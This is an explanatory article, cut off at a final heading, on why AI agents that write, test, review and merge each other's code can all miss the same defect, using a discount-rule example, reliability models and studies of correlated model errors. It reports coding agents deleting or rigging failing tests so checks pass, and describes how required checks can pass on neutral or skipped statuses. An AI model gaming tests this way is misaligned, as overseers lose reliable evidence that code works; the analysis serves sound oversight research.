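# Coordination risk when AI agents test, review and merge each other's software

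## How AI agents write, test, review and merge software

In agentic software development, AI systems carry out most of the steps between a request for a feature and the running program. A coding agent writes the change. It is an AI system that edits files, runs commands and submits changes to a repository, where the program's code is stored. Other agents write tests for the change, review it for mistakes, approve it and merge it into the rest of the program. People usually still choose the task, and on some teams a person gives the final approval, but another agent may be the only one to read the change closely. Coordination risk is the risk that a defect gets through this process even though every step is reported as successful.

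Software teams have relied on a second person to check code for half a century. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues, 2026) dates the first rigorous form of review to 1976, when Michael Fagan introduced inspections. Small teams met in person, worked through checklists and approved code only after verifying every fix. Lighter methods replaced these meetings. Open-source projects reviewed changes by email, and after the code-hosting platform GitHub launched in 2008, review moved to web pages where each change waits for someone's approval. Teams then added automated tests to catch trivial faults before a person reviewed the code. AI has strained this process because it speeds up writing code far more than reviewing it. At the AI company Anthropic, code output per engineer grew 200% in a year and review became the bottleneck, according to the company's *Bringing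 Code Review to Claude Code*. Kamalı and colleagues argue that review is now the main control on the quality of AI-written code. The obvious remedy is to have AI review code too, and GitHub's own AI reviewer now handles more than one in five code reviews on the platform, according to the company's *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting*.

### A discount rule, from request to release

Suppose a web shop wants to give 10% off every order of €100 or more. Someone enters this request as a task. An orchestrator, an agent that assigns work to other agents and combines their results, passes the task to a coding agent.

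The shop builds its live site from a shared copy of the code, called the main branch. Contributors do not edit main directly. Each one works on a separate branch and saves progress as commits. Each commit identifies one exact state of the code, called a revision. Test results and approvals apply to a specific revision. If a contributor later commits a change to two more lines, that creates a new revision that, strictly speaking, nobody has tested or approved.

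The coding agent starts from the request and a particular revision of the repository. GitHub's coding agent can research the repository, plan the work and change code on a branch before it opens anything for discussion, according to GitHub's *Overview of Copilot cloud agent*. It works in its own temporary environment, where it can run automated tests. For the discount, it returns a few lines that compare the order total with 100 and multiply by 0.9, plus a written summary. Later steps rely on that summary as an account of what the shop wanted. If the agent misreads "€100 or more" as "more than €100", the code and the summary can agree with each other and both be wrong.

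A test agent takes the new code, and perhaps the original request, and returns tests. Each test runs the program on a chosen input and compares the result with an expected answer. For example, an order of €150 should cost €135, and an order of €50 should still cost €50. The source of the expected answer is called the test oracle. If the oracle is the request, an order of exactly €100 should cost €90, and the new code fails. If the test agent derives the expected answer from the code instead, it will expect €100, and the code passes. Later steps receive only the passing result. GitHub's *Agent pull requests are everywhere. Here’s how to review them* warns reviewers that code can pass every test and still be wrong, and advises them to ask for a new test that fails on the old code. It also warns that some coding agents respond to a failed test run by deleting the tests or changing the test command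 so that it always succeeds.

The coding agent now opens a pull request, which is a proposal to merge its branch's changes into main. According to GitHub's *About pull requests*, the pull request's page shows the description and discussion, the commits, the results of automated tests, the changed lines (the "diff") and any unmet conditions for merging. Those conditions come from branch protection, the platform's rules on which approvals and checks are required for a branch. A required check runs one revision's automated tests and produces a status, and it must pass before the platform allows the merge. When Copilot pushes changes, GitHub by default doesn't run its automated workflows until someone clicks to allow them, because the workflows may have access to secrets such as passwords.

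A required check can be satisfied without a test passing. Under the rules in GitHub's *About protected branches*, a check is satisfied if its status is "successful", "skipped" or "neutral". Any person or program with write access to the repository can set a status, unless the team names the one app whose statuses it accepts. Administrators are exempt from branch protection by default. So a reviewer who sees that the discount change has met all its required checks knows that acceptable statuses arrived for this revision, but not whether any test tried an order of exactly €100.

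A review agent, which is an AI system, then examines the proposed change and comments on it, approves it or rejects it. It receives the diff and the description, and can usually open the rest of the code. Often several agents review the same change. *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026), from the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, describes an orchestrator that starts up to seven specialist review agents for areas such as security, performance and documentation. Each agent returns findings with a severity rating. The orchestrator removes duplicates, discards findings it judges speculative and posts the verdict. Cloudflare set it to lean toward approval, so one warning in an otherwise clean change does not block the merge. Small changes also get fewer review agents. If the change to the discount rule were ten lines or fewer and touched no security-related file, Cloudflare's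 rules would class it as trivial and assign one general reviewer, with a cheaper model as orchestrator, even though a pricing mistake in a short change can be expensive.

The approval step records the reviewer's verdict so that it counts toward branch protection, and companies differ on whether an AI can give that approval. Anthropic leaves it to a person. In September 2026, GitHub began letting administrators count Copilot's approval toward the required number (*Copilot code review can now approve pull requests*, 2026). The setting is off by default, administrators can limit it to certain files, and new commits cancel the approval. With the setting on, according to GitHub, Copilot's approval satisfies the rule just as a teammate's would. A few days earlier, in late August, GitHub (2026) had extended automatic AI review to pull requests that bots write, including those of its own coding agent,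 though it also states that another reviewer must approve Copilot's pull requests. The person or agent that merges the code can see the approvals, but the record doesn't show how closely anyone looked at the code.

While the discount rule waited, other changes went into main. A merge agent combines the approved pull request with the current main to produce a new revision of main. GitHub's Agent Merge feature reads the pull request, fixes whatever is blocking it and merges it as soon as the platform allows. When two changes overlap in the text, Copilot can bring main into the branch, resolve the conflict, check that the tests still pass and push the result, according to GitHub's *Ask @copilot to resolve merge conflicts on pull requests* (2026). The review agent never saw the resulting revision. GitHub can withdraw every earlier approval when the diff changes, but in general teams must switch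 this option on. Teams can also use a merge queue, where GitHub builds a temporary branch from the latest main, the changes ahead in line and the new change, then runs the required checks on the combination.

Deployment puts the merged revision on the live servers. A team can require a successful trial deployment before the merge. Otherwise deployment relies on the earlier steps, and the discount rule is next tested when a customer has exactly €100 in the basket.

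### How a wrong price gets through

Even if all of these steps work as intended, the shop can still charge the wrong amount, or charge the right amount without anyone having checked it. This can happen in three ways.

Checkers can miss the same defect. For example, the coding agent wrongly writes "more than €100", the test agent copies that limit from the code into its expected answers, and the review agent approves the code because it agrees with the tests. Two checkers have correlated errors when they make errors on the same cases more often than expected by chance. Correlated errors can make a second check much less useful than it seems.

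Changes that are each correct can conflict when combined. While the discount rule waits for approval, another agent switches the shop's order totals from euros to cents, and once both changes are in main, an order of €2 earns the discount. This is called a semantic conflict. The two changes are in different files, so the text merges cleanly, and the reviewers of each change were right about what they read. GitHub warns that such conflicts can occur when a team uses "loose" checks, which let a branch merge without first being updated with the latest changes from main, so tests may start to fail only after the merge. Rerunning the tests on the combined code would expose this conflict, since a €50 order would no longer cost €50, but it would not expose a conflict that no test covers. Cloudflare acknowledges that its review agents also have limits. They can flag a change to an interface that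 other systems depend on, but cannot verify that all of those systems have been updated.

An approval can also count even when no check is known to have happened. For example, the review agent times out on the discount change, the orchestrator treats the lack of findings as a clean result, and the platform records an approval. The discount code may be correct, but this is still an unchecked approval, because nothing in the record shows that an independent reviewer examined the change.

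Existing products allow something close to this. Anthropic's *Code Review* describes a service whose findings neither approve nor block a pull request. Its check always ends with a neutral status, even after an error or a timeout. GitHub accepts "neutral" as a pass, so if a team made this review a required check, a review that never finished would still meet the requirement. Cloudflare's system has a deliberate override that lets a human reviewer force an approval by commenting "break glass", whatever the agents found. Engineers used it 288 times in the first month, on 0.6% of proposed changes. Cloudflare tracks these overrides, so they can at least be told apart from approvals that followed a review.

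Agents can also copy each other's bad conduct, which can make all of these failures more frequent. For example, an agent might get the discount rule merged by disabling a failing test, and an agent working on shipping fees the next day might find the disabled test and do the same. GitHub describes a milder version, in which coding agents look for existing code to imitate, so a duplicated function that slips through review becomes the model for further copies. This is a practitioner's warning about duplication, and whether agents pick up cheating in the same way needs separate evidence.

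These failures are worth distinguishing because they need different fixes. A better review agent might notice the wrong limit in the discount rule, but it would not catch the switch to cents, which was not in the diff it read, or prevent its own timeout.

### When agents check other agents

If a coding agent working alone misreads "€100 or more", it produces an ordinary bug that a colleague who knows the shop's prices has a fair chance of noticing. In a pipeline, other agents build on the misreading. The summary repeats it, the tests may build it in, and the review agent finds the code, summary and tests consistent. The pull request then has a passed check, a clean review and an approval, which look like separate confirmations but may all stem from one phrase that the coding agent got wrong. Volume makes this worse, because one developer can start a dozen agent sessions before lunch, as GitHub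 notes, leaving more unfinished changes that can conflict and less time for a person to read any of them.

Extra agents can still be useful, because separate runs of the same model sometimes find different bugs, and models from different companies can catch bugs that the others miss. *GitHub Copilot brings multiple AI reviewers to the same code change* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports a GitHub test on ReviewBench, a benchmark of 219 proposed changes from open-source projects. With a budget of $3 per review, the best single-model setup caught 61.3% of the critical bugs, while OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 together caught 66.2%. Since the budget was the same, the gain came from the mix of models. The gain was modest, and the pair still missed about a third of the critical bugs.

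The way a system combines reviewers' findings also affects which problems it reports. Copilot's cheapest tier, Lite, gives a change to four reviewers and publishes a comment only when enough of them report the same problem. If only one of the four notices that the discount starts a cent too late, the vote can discard that finding. In the middle tier, Balanced, three reviewer models report problems and another model combines their findings without a vote, according to GitHub's *Copilot code review* (2026). A model that combines findings can open files outside the proposed change. In one of GitHub's examples, a reviewer warned that an app could crash when a product was missing, but Copilot had reason to drop the warning because a separate file already handled missing products.

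Pogorelec reports that in GitHub's tests, Balanced caught an estimated 61% of issues with three reviewers, while Lite caught 57% with four. The two aren't directly comparable, because a Balanced review also costs about six times as much. Max, the most thorough tier, caught 67% at roughly forty times the price of Lite. It runs eight reviewers across three models, plus one more to check and combine their findings.

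## Why several checks can miss the same defect

The miss rates of several review agents can be multiplied only if the agents miss defects independently. Suppose one agent misses 10% of the defects in the changes it reads, and a team adds a second that also misses 10%. If their misses are independent, the second agent will miss a tenth of what the first let through, so the pair will miss 1%. Five such agents would miss only one defect in 100,000. Agents that tend to miss the same defects will let more through than this calculation predicts.

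That calculation works only if the agents' misses are independent, meaning that the second agent is no more likely to miss a defect the first has missed than to miss any other. Usually they aren't independent, because some defects are harder to spot than others. Most reviewers would notice a discount of 90% where the shop wanted 10%, but many would miss "more than €100" where the shop wanted "€100 or more". A defect that one reviewer has missed is probably subtle, so the next reviewer is less likely than usual to catch it. The joint miss rate, the share of defects that every checker misses, is then above 1% and can be several times higher.

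### Hard defects and easy defects

Eckhardt and Lee (1985) derived the size of this effect in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*. Their NASA report concerned programs that fail on the same input, because engineers at the time hoped to make software safer by running several versions of it side by side. In *Modeling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000) extended many of these results to methods of finding faults in a single program, which is closer to code review.

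For reviewers, the argument goes like this. Let θ(x) be the chance that a reviewer picked at random from some population misses defect x. The population could be all possible runs of one model with one prompt. Pick two reviewers separately and show both of them defect x. Neither influences the other, so the chance that both miss it is θ(x) times θ(x), or θ(x)². To get the joint miss rate, average this over all defects, which gives E[θ²], where E stands for the average. The tempting sum instead takes the average miss rate first and squares it afterwards, which gives (E[θ])². The gap between the two is the variance of θ, a measure of how much difficulty differs from one defect to the next:

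E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

Multiplying the miss rates of two reviewers from the same population never overstates the chance that both miss a defect. The true chance equals that product plus the variance in the miss rate across defects, which is never negative. The product is exact only if every defect is equally hard to find. Eckhardt and Lee proved the equivalent result for programs, which fail independently only if θ, the probability that a randomly chosen program fails on a given input, is the same for practically all inputs.

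Suppose a tenth of all defects are hard and reviewers miss 82% of those, but only 2% of the rest. A single reviewer then misses 0.1 × 0.82 + 0.9 × 0.02, or 10% of all defects. Two reviewers both miss 0.1 × 0.82² + 0.9 × 0.02², or about 6.8%. If their misses were independent, both would miss only 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%. The remaining 5.8 percentage points, approximately, come from the variance in miss rates between hard defects and the rest. The second reviewer therefore catches only about a third of the defects the first one missed, rather than the 90% the team would expect if misses were independent.

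| Number of reviewers | Joint miss rate if misses were independent | Joint miss rate with a hard tenth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 6.8% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.5% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 3.7% |

Extra reviewers still help in this example, but slowly. After the second reviewer, nearly all the remaining defects come from the hard tenth, and each further reviewer catches only 18% of them.

The error from multiplying failure rates can be much larger when failures are rare. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) gives a small example in which a randomly chosen program fails on 0.58% of inputs. Multiplying that rate by itself predicts that two such programs would both fail on about 0.0034% of inputs. The correct figure is 0.37%, roughly a hundred times higher.

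Two reviewers can work independently, in that they never communicate, and still make errors that are statistically dependent. Eckhardt and Lee's model assumes perfect separation between reviewers, yet it gives a joint miss rate of 6.8%. So starting each review agent in a fresh session doesn't make its misses statistically independent. Real pipelines usually have less separation than the model assumes. If both review agents read the coding agent's summary, one misleading sentence in it can cause both to miss the same defect, and the joint miss rate can be higher than the model predicts.

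The model's main weakness is that θ(x) is hard to measure. Littlewood and colleagues point out that estimating it for even one input would take many separately developed programs, which no ordinary project could afford. This is less of a problem with AI reviewers, since a team can run the same agent fifty times on a known bug and count the misses. But the team can only do this with known bugs, which are probably easier to find than those still undiscovered.

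### A second kind of reviewer

Eckhardt and Lee's reviewers all come from one population, so they all find the same defects hard. In 1989 Littlewood and Miller dropped this assumption in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*. Let θA(x) be the chance that a reviewer of kind A misses defect x, and θB(x) the chance for kind B. For instance, A and B could be models from different companies, or a model and a person. The joint miss rate for one of each is:

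E[θA θB] = E[θA] E[θB] + Cov(θA, θB)

The last term, the covariance, is positive if the two kinds tend to have difficulty with the same defects, zero if their difficulties are unrelated, and negative if each tends to catch the defects that the other misses.

Suppose reviewers A and B each find a tenth of defects hard, and no defect is hard for both. Each misses 82% of its hard defects and 2% of the rest. For the two tenths of defects that are hard for one reviewer, the probability that both miss is 0.82 × 0.02. For the other eight tenths, it is 0.02 × 0.02. The joint miss rate is then about 0.36%, which is better than the 1% that independence would give. Each reviewer still misses 10% of defects on its own, so the improvement comes entirely from the two mostly missing different defects.

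With these numbers, the joint miss rate is 0.36% plus 0.64 times the share of defects that are hard for both A and B. If half of the tenth of defects that are hard for A are also hard for B, the pair misses about 3.6% of all defects, ten times as many as with no overlap. If the overlap is 1% of all defects, as chance would produce, the rate goes back to exactly 1%.

Littlewood and colleagues report that Littlewood and Miller calculated the covariance for two sets of experimental programs and found it positive in one and negative in the other. Littlewood and colleagues describe the negative case as rather contrived and see no way to justify assuming negative covariance in a real project. Even when the covariance is positive, one each of A and B should beat two of the same kind on average, if A and B are equally good and their difficulties differ at all. Similarly, a team with three equally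 good kinds of reviewer and room for five should spread them as evenly as possible, two, two and one, if any single objection is enough to stop a change.

Both conditions matter. A different kind of reviewer can be too weak to be worth adding. If B missed 70% of hard defects and 70% of easy ones, its misses would be independent of A's, but the pair would still miss 7% of all defects, slightly more than two reviewers of kind A. Littlewood and colleagues show that if the system blocks a change only when two of three reviewers object, mixing kinds can make it worse than using one kind, even when all the kinds are equally good.

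### Author, tests and reviewer

The same reasoning applies to the whole pipeline, where a defect gets into the program only if the author makes a mistake and both the tests and the reviewer miss it. Let x now be a point in the task where a mistake is possible, such as how to treat an order of exactly €100. Let α(x) be the chance that the author makes the mistake, τ(x) the chance that the tests miss it and ρ(x) the chance that the reviewer misses it. The share of points at which a defect gets through is then E[α τ ρ].

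Suppose all three steps have the same profile as before, with an 82% chance of failure on a hard tenth of points and 2% on the rest. Multiplying their average failure rates gives a 0.1% chance that all three fail. The actual chance is 5.5%, because the steps are all likely to fail on the same points.

The pipeline also changes which defects reach the reviewer. Hard points make up a tenth of the places where a mistake is possible, but they account for 82% of the mistakes the author makes and over 99% of those that survive the tests. A reviewer that would miss 10% of randomly placed defects misses about 82% of the defects that reach it, so a good score on planted bugs can greatly overstate what a reviewer adds at the end of a pipeline. A reviewer that missed 30% of defects at hard and easy points alike would miss three times as many planted bugs, but in the pipeline it would let through only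 2% instead of 5.5%.

This product assumes that the steps don't influence each other at any given point. That assumption fails when a test agent copies its expected answers from the code. The tests then pass wherever the author made a mistake, so τ(x) rises to 1 there and the pipeline effectively loses one of its checks.

### Twenty-seven programs for one specification

In N-version programming, which dates from the late 1970s, separate teams write several versions of a program from the same specification. All versions run on each input, and the system uses the majority answer. If the versions fail independently, the vote can be very reliable even when the individual programs are mediocre. Some supporters argued that each version would therefore need less testing.

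Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. They asked 27 students at two American universities to write the same program without discussing it with each other. The program reads simulated radar data and decides whether to launch a missile interceptor. Each student received 15 sample inputs with the correct outputs. Each finished program had to pass its own set of 200 random acceptance tests, because a common set could have filtered out the same faults from every program. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on one million further inputs and compared the results with those of a 28th program that had already been through several million tests.

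Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst gave correct results on 99% of inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* calculates from the published failure rates that this would have happened on only about 127 inputs if failures were independent. On two of the inputs, eight programs failed together.

The causes look a lot like the subtle defects in the worked example. Four students assumed that they could compare the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong results in borderline cases when the computer rounds its numbers. Others forgot one of the two ways that three points can lie on a straight line. About half of the faults occurred in more than one program. A shared classroom doesn't explain this, since the common faults that Knight and Leveson had analysed all involved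 students from both universities. They suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone, or that testing removes the individual slips and leaves the common misunderstandings.

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading proponent of N-version programming, and several of his former students rejected the result. They argued that Knight and Leveson had used a casual process with classroom programmers and too little testing, and that UCLA's own experiments, with stricter methods, had found few identical faults. Knight and Leveson responded about five years later in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Their programs failed on 0.07% of inputs on average, far less often than those in the UCLA experiments that reported failure rates. They found no sign that the UCLA group had ever tested whether programs failed independently. Counting identical faults doesn't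 test this, because different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. A NASA-led study of 20 programs from four universities had also confirmed that failures were not independent, and one of the critics, John Kelly, had taken part in it.

The reply is convincing, but only on a narrow question. The experiment covered one problem, with programs of at most about 1,000 lines. Knight and Leveson never claimed that N-version programming was useless. On average, a vote among three of their programs cut failures from 700 inputs in a million for a single program to about 40, though the published rates imply about one in a million if the failures had been independent.

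One of the critics' objections deserves more weight for programs than for reviewers. Two programs that fail on the same input may give different wrong answers, and comparing the answers would reveal a problem. Comparing reviews gives no such warning when two reviewers miss the same defect, because both approve the change even if they missed it for different reasons.

### The experiment again, with coding agents

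In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI in place of the students. They gave the original specification to five coding tools running 23 models and asked for versions in Python, Rust and Pascal. Of 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests. On a million inputs, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 times expected if they had failed independently.

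Most of the shared failures came from one geometric test. The specification requires programs to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. The correct method is to find the smallest circle that contains all three points. Many programs instead found the circle that passes through all three, which can be much larger. Changing the tool or the programming language did not prevent this. Among pairs in which both programs had failures, 55% of pairs from different tools failed on exactly the same inputs, compared with 65% of pairs from the same tool.

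Voting still cut the average number of failures per million inputs from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three, and Ron and colleagues conclude that N-version programming with agents is worthwhile. Much of that drop came from outvoting one very bad program, which failed 10,469 times. Without it, the average for single programs would have been about 173. Of all possible groups of three, 68% never failed, while the rest failed about 416 times on average, close to the maximum of 419. A vote removes a mistake that only one program makes, but if two of the three make the same mistake, the group makes it too.

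### Do language models make the same mistakes?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examines shared errors in over 350 language models. It uses two public collections of multiple-choice answers, one from Stanford's Helm leaderboard with 71 models and one from Hugging Face with 349. For every pair of models, it measures how often the two chose the same wrong answer on questions that both got wrong. On Helm, they did so about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On Hugging Face, where most questions have ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

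Kim and colleagues then examined which pairs of models agreed most on their errors. After allowing for accuracy and other traits, agreement was about 2 percentage points higher on Helm and 7 points higher on Hugging Face when both models came from the same company. On Helm, a model one standard deviation more accurate than average had about 5 points higher agreement with other models, and agreement rose further when both models were accurate. A team that chooses two excellent models as reviewers will therefore tend to get similar mistakes from both, even when different companies built them. In one extreme case, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

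Kim and colleagues measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. An agreement of 60% therefore does not mean that a second reviewer misses 60% of the defects the first one missed. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, distinguish this measure from how often both models are wrong when at least one is. Their distinction is important for a reviewer that only approves or rejects, because it can miss a defect in only one way, by approving the change. For that reviewer, how often both models are wrong matters much more than whether their wrong answers match.

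In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of questions, but a majority vote scored only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, because the majority repeatedly outvoted models that had the right answer. The vote in Copilot's cheapest review tier could discard correct minority findings in the same way. In code, however, a lone objection is sometimes easy to check, because someone can run the program on the disputed input.

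Multiple-choice tests also differ from review because the model picks an answer to a short question instead of looking for errors in someone else's long answer. Kim and colleagues came a little closer to review when they used one model's answers to grade the others. The grading model gave too much credit to models weaker than itself because it accepted wrong answers that it would have given too. The effect was often stronger for models from its own company. A review agent that shares the coding agent's misreading of "€100 or more" could approve the discount rule in the same way. Experiments on code reviewers themselves are needed to measure how often this happens in real review.

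### When every model fails

Chen's *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) measures joint failure directly, by counting the questions that every model gets wrong. It covers 67 models from 21 providers. On a set of 63 hard programming problems, all 18 models tested failed the same five, or 7.9%. With so few problems, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 18%. The models were writing code, so this is evidence about blind spots they share as writers, and only indirect evidence about reviewers.

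Chen also found that multiple choice can hide joint failure. On a set of difficult science questions with answer options, every question was answered correctly by at least one model. When Chen asked 79 of them again without the options, all the models got the same ten wrong (12.7%). A likely reason is that when dozens of models choose between a few options, at least one will probably guess correctly. A code reviewer has no list of possible bugs to choose from, so multiple-choice tests may make a panel of models look safer than it would be in review.

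Chen also shows that comparing reviewers only in pairs doesn't reveal how many defects all of them miss. A team has to count those defects directly. For example, if three reviewers each miss ten of 100 defects, and each pair has five misses in common, those could be the same five for every pair, in which case all three reviewers miss them. With the same pairwise figures, they could also be a different five for each pair, in which case every defect is caught by at least one reviewer. On a set of mathematics problems, all 67 models failed together on 5.2%, while a standard statistical model fitted to every pairwise correlation predicted 2.3%.

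Panels of AI judges, which assess text or other models' answers, show a similar pattern. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), all nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when fewer than one would be expected if they erred independently. The title refers to the number of independent votes that the correlated panel is worth. The standard formula for this is k / (1 + (k − 1)φ), where k is the number of judges and φ is their average correlation. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.39, the result is 2.18.

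Asking a stronger model to look at doubtful cases may not solve the problem either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared a small, cheap judging model called Jev with several language models on tasks such as grading essays and chatbot replies. On the errors that Jev was most confident about, 96% of the language models' verdicts repeated its wrong answer, compared with about 50% expected if the models erred independently. More expensive models from the same companies also repeated these errors. Some of this may be disagreement with the human graders about how strict to be, since many of the tasks have no single correct mark. But a system that sends only uncertain cases to a second reviewer will miss the mistakes that the first reviewer is sure about, and the second reviewer might well have agreed with them anyway.

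### Shared flaws or hard questions

None of this proves that the models share a defect, because uneven difficulty alone produces clusters of joint errors in Eckhardt and Lee's formula. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) reports that all 32 judges disagreed with the human answer on 38 items in one dataset, where fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. The paper notes that hard items could explain such a cluster without any shared flaw. Wrong answer keys could also produce one. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* checked for this and found that removing suspect answers changed the average shared error by only about 5%.

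The best remedy depends on why the checks missed the same defect, even though the cause doesn't change how many bugs reach customers. If the defect is hard for every model to detect, adding a second model won't help much, and a different method, such as a test based on the original request, may do better. If only related models miss it, an unrelated model should catch it.

The evidence for choosing reviewers by company is fairly weak. Chen found slightly higher correlations within model families than between them, 0.53 against 0.46 on one set of questions and 0.40 against 0.38 on a harder one. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports that when small models estimated rough quantities, those from the same family were not distinguishably more correlated than others. Choosing a second reviewer from a different company therefore doesn't guarantee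 that it will miss different defects.

Tieman and Markou tried to find a better guide. They collected answers from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts and measured how well each pair of models' answers compressed together. Answers that share more structure compress better. On ten unrelated benchmarks, they then compared each pair's shared errors with the number expected from other models' choices on the same questions, which removes much of the effect of hard questions and tempting wrong options. Pairs whose answers compressed less well together shared fewer errors on all ten benchmarks, though the relationship was modest. Under a majority vote, groups of five models chosen this way gave about 10% fewer wrong answers than equally capable groups. Some pairs of models therefore complement each other better than others, but this reduction is much smaller than the one in the worked example, where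 a second, near-perfectly complementary kind of reviewer cut the joint miss rate from 6.8% to 0.36%.

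## When the tests repeat the mistakes in the code

A required check compares what a program does with what somebody expected it to do. If the expectation is wrong, a program can pass by making the same mistake. Deciding what the correct output should be is difficult, and testers call this the test-oracle problem. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) lists several possible oracles, including existing assertions, new tests based on the requirement, a reference program and a person's judgement. It also notes that running more tests samples more of the program's behaviour but does not confirm that the expected outcomes are right. A test agent that can see the finished code has an easier option than any of these, which is to use the code's own output as the expected result.

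### How a passing test certifies a bug

In the discount example, the coding agent reads "€100 or more" as "more than €100" and writes:

```python
def price_after_discount(total):
    if total > 100:
        return total * 0.9
    return total
```

The test agent opens the file and looks for cases worth testing. It picks an order of exactly €100, which is a good choice, because this is the only input on which the code is wrong. It then needs an expected price. It follows the code, sees that 100 is not greater than 100, concludes that the function returns the total unchanged, and writes:

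```python
assert price_after_discount(100) == 100
```

The test should check for 90, but it checks for 100, the same wrong value the function returns. The required check therefore passes, even though the customer pays €10 too much. A review agent that opens the test file will find a test for the boundary.

If a developer later notices the mistake and changes `>` to `>=`, the function returns 90, the test's assertion fails, and the platform blocks the correct fix until someone edits the test. A coding agent told to make every test pass could put the bug back.

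Regression tests copy a program's current output on purpose, to warn a team when a later change alters behaviour that users rely on. This practice assumes that the current behaviour is right, which is reasonable for a program that has worked for years but not for a function that an agent wrote a minute ago.

### Hiding the code from the test writer

Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, measured how much seeing faulty code harms the tests a model writes. They started with three public collections of Python exercises: HumanEval+ with 164 exercises, MBPP with 974, and BigCodeBench with 1,140 harder ones that use 139 software libraries. Each exercise has a description, a correct reference program and a set of tests. Five models wrote ten solutions to every exercise: Claude Haiku 4.5, Llama 3.3 (70B), DeepSeek-V4-Flash and two small OpenAI models,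 GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5-mini.

The researchers kept the programs that gave a wrong answer on at least one reference test and threw out those that crashed. They also dropped any program that failed more than half of the reference tests, since almost any test would expose it. If an exercise still had several faulty programs, they kept the one that failed the fewest tests. The results therefore apply to bugs that are fairly hard to find.

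The models then wrote tests for these programs. A test counted as detecting a fault if it failed on the faulty program and passed on the reference program. In one workflow, the model wrote its tests in the same conversation that contained the request and the faulty program, as happens when a developer asks an assistant for code and then for tests. In the other, the model started a fresh session and was given only the task description, as it would be if the tests were written before the code. Tests written in the same conversation detected about 14% of the faults, and tests written in a fresh session detected 25%. All five models detected more faults without the code, by 8 to 18 percentage points.

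A fresh session is not enough if the test agent reads the code. In a separate comparison, every run started in a fresh session, and the model received the original task description, the code or both. Adding the code to the description cut detection by 13 points on average. Adding the description to the code as a safeguard improved detection by only about 2 points over the code alone, and the difference was not statistically significant for any of the models.

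Prompts that asked for more careful reasoning did not remove the effect either. Konstantinou and colleagues had models summarise the code before writing tests, or reason first about the expected behaviour (chain-of-thought). In a third method, chain-of-verification, the model wrote tests, answered questions meant to expose mistakes in them and then corrected them. When the model could see the code, all three methods detected 13 to 16 points fewer faults than a plain prompt with only the description. With chain-of-verification, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote 7,789 tests, compared with 4,374 from the description alone, but the larger set found fewer faults.

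Coverage, the share of the program's lines that the tests run, doesn't explain the gap, since it averaged between 95% and 99% in both workflows for every model. Tests based only on the description often triggered faulty behaviour less frequently than other tests did, but they were better at flagging it as wrong. This suggests that the weakness lies in the expected values, though Konstantinou and colleagues did not check those values directly. On MBPP, even tests based on three deliberately vaguer versions of the descriptions detected 11 to 14 points more faults than tests based on the full description plus the code.

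The exercises are mostly single functions with everything relevant in the description, and the models are small or older. A stronger model may be more likely to notice that the code contradicts the request. In a large repository, though, a test agent may need to read some code to find out how to run the feature. Tests from agents that had never seen the code still caught only 25% of these faults, which deserves as much attention as the gap.

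### Blind spots that more tests do not fill

A model's tests can also miss the mistakes it makes in its code when it writes the tests without seeing that code. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation*, collected 1,840 programming contest problems and, for each problem, an average of about 37 wrong programs that contestants had submitted. They asked three open models to write 50 tests per problem from the problem description. The tests often exposed fewer than 60% of the wrong programs, and they exposed every wrong program on fewer than 10% of problems. The models' own solutions passed these tests easily. On problems that had official tests, the solutions did substantially better on the models' tests than on the official ones.

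Ma and colleagues also mapped which tests each wrong program failed. Errors in model-written programs clustered tightly, while those in human-written programs were spread widely. They conclude that model-written tests concentrate on the mistakes that models typically make and neglect human ones. If agents write all the code in a pipeline, the narrow range of mistakes should be easier to test for. But the models easily passed their own tests, which suggests that they don't write tests that target their own weaknesses unless someone makes them do so.

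Adding more tests did not solve the problem. In another experiment, the researchers took the expected outputs from a correct program and kept adding random inputs. Detection still levelled off below 100%, because many of the tests exposed the same wrong programs. Ma and colleagues explain this with the formula that gave the number of independent votes in a panel of AI judges. It implies that if the average correlation between tests is ρ, any number of them is equivalent to at most 1/ρ independent tests. If ρ is 0.2 and each test has a 20% chance of exposing a certain wrong program, an unlimited number of tests is equivalent to only five independent ones, which would expose the program with a probability of about 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. The models in the study date from 2024 and early 2025, so the detection rates are probably out of date, but the limit applies to any set of tests this correlated.

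### Checks that go missing

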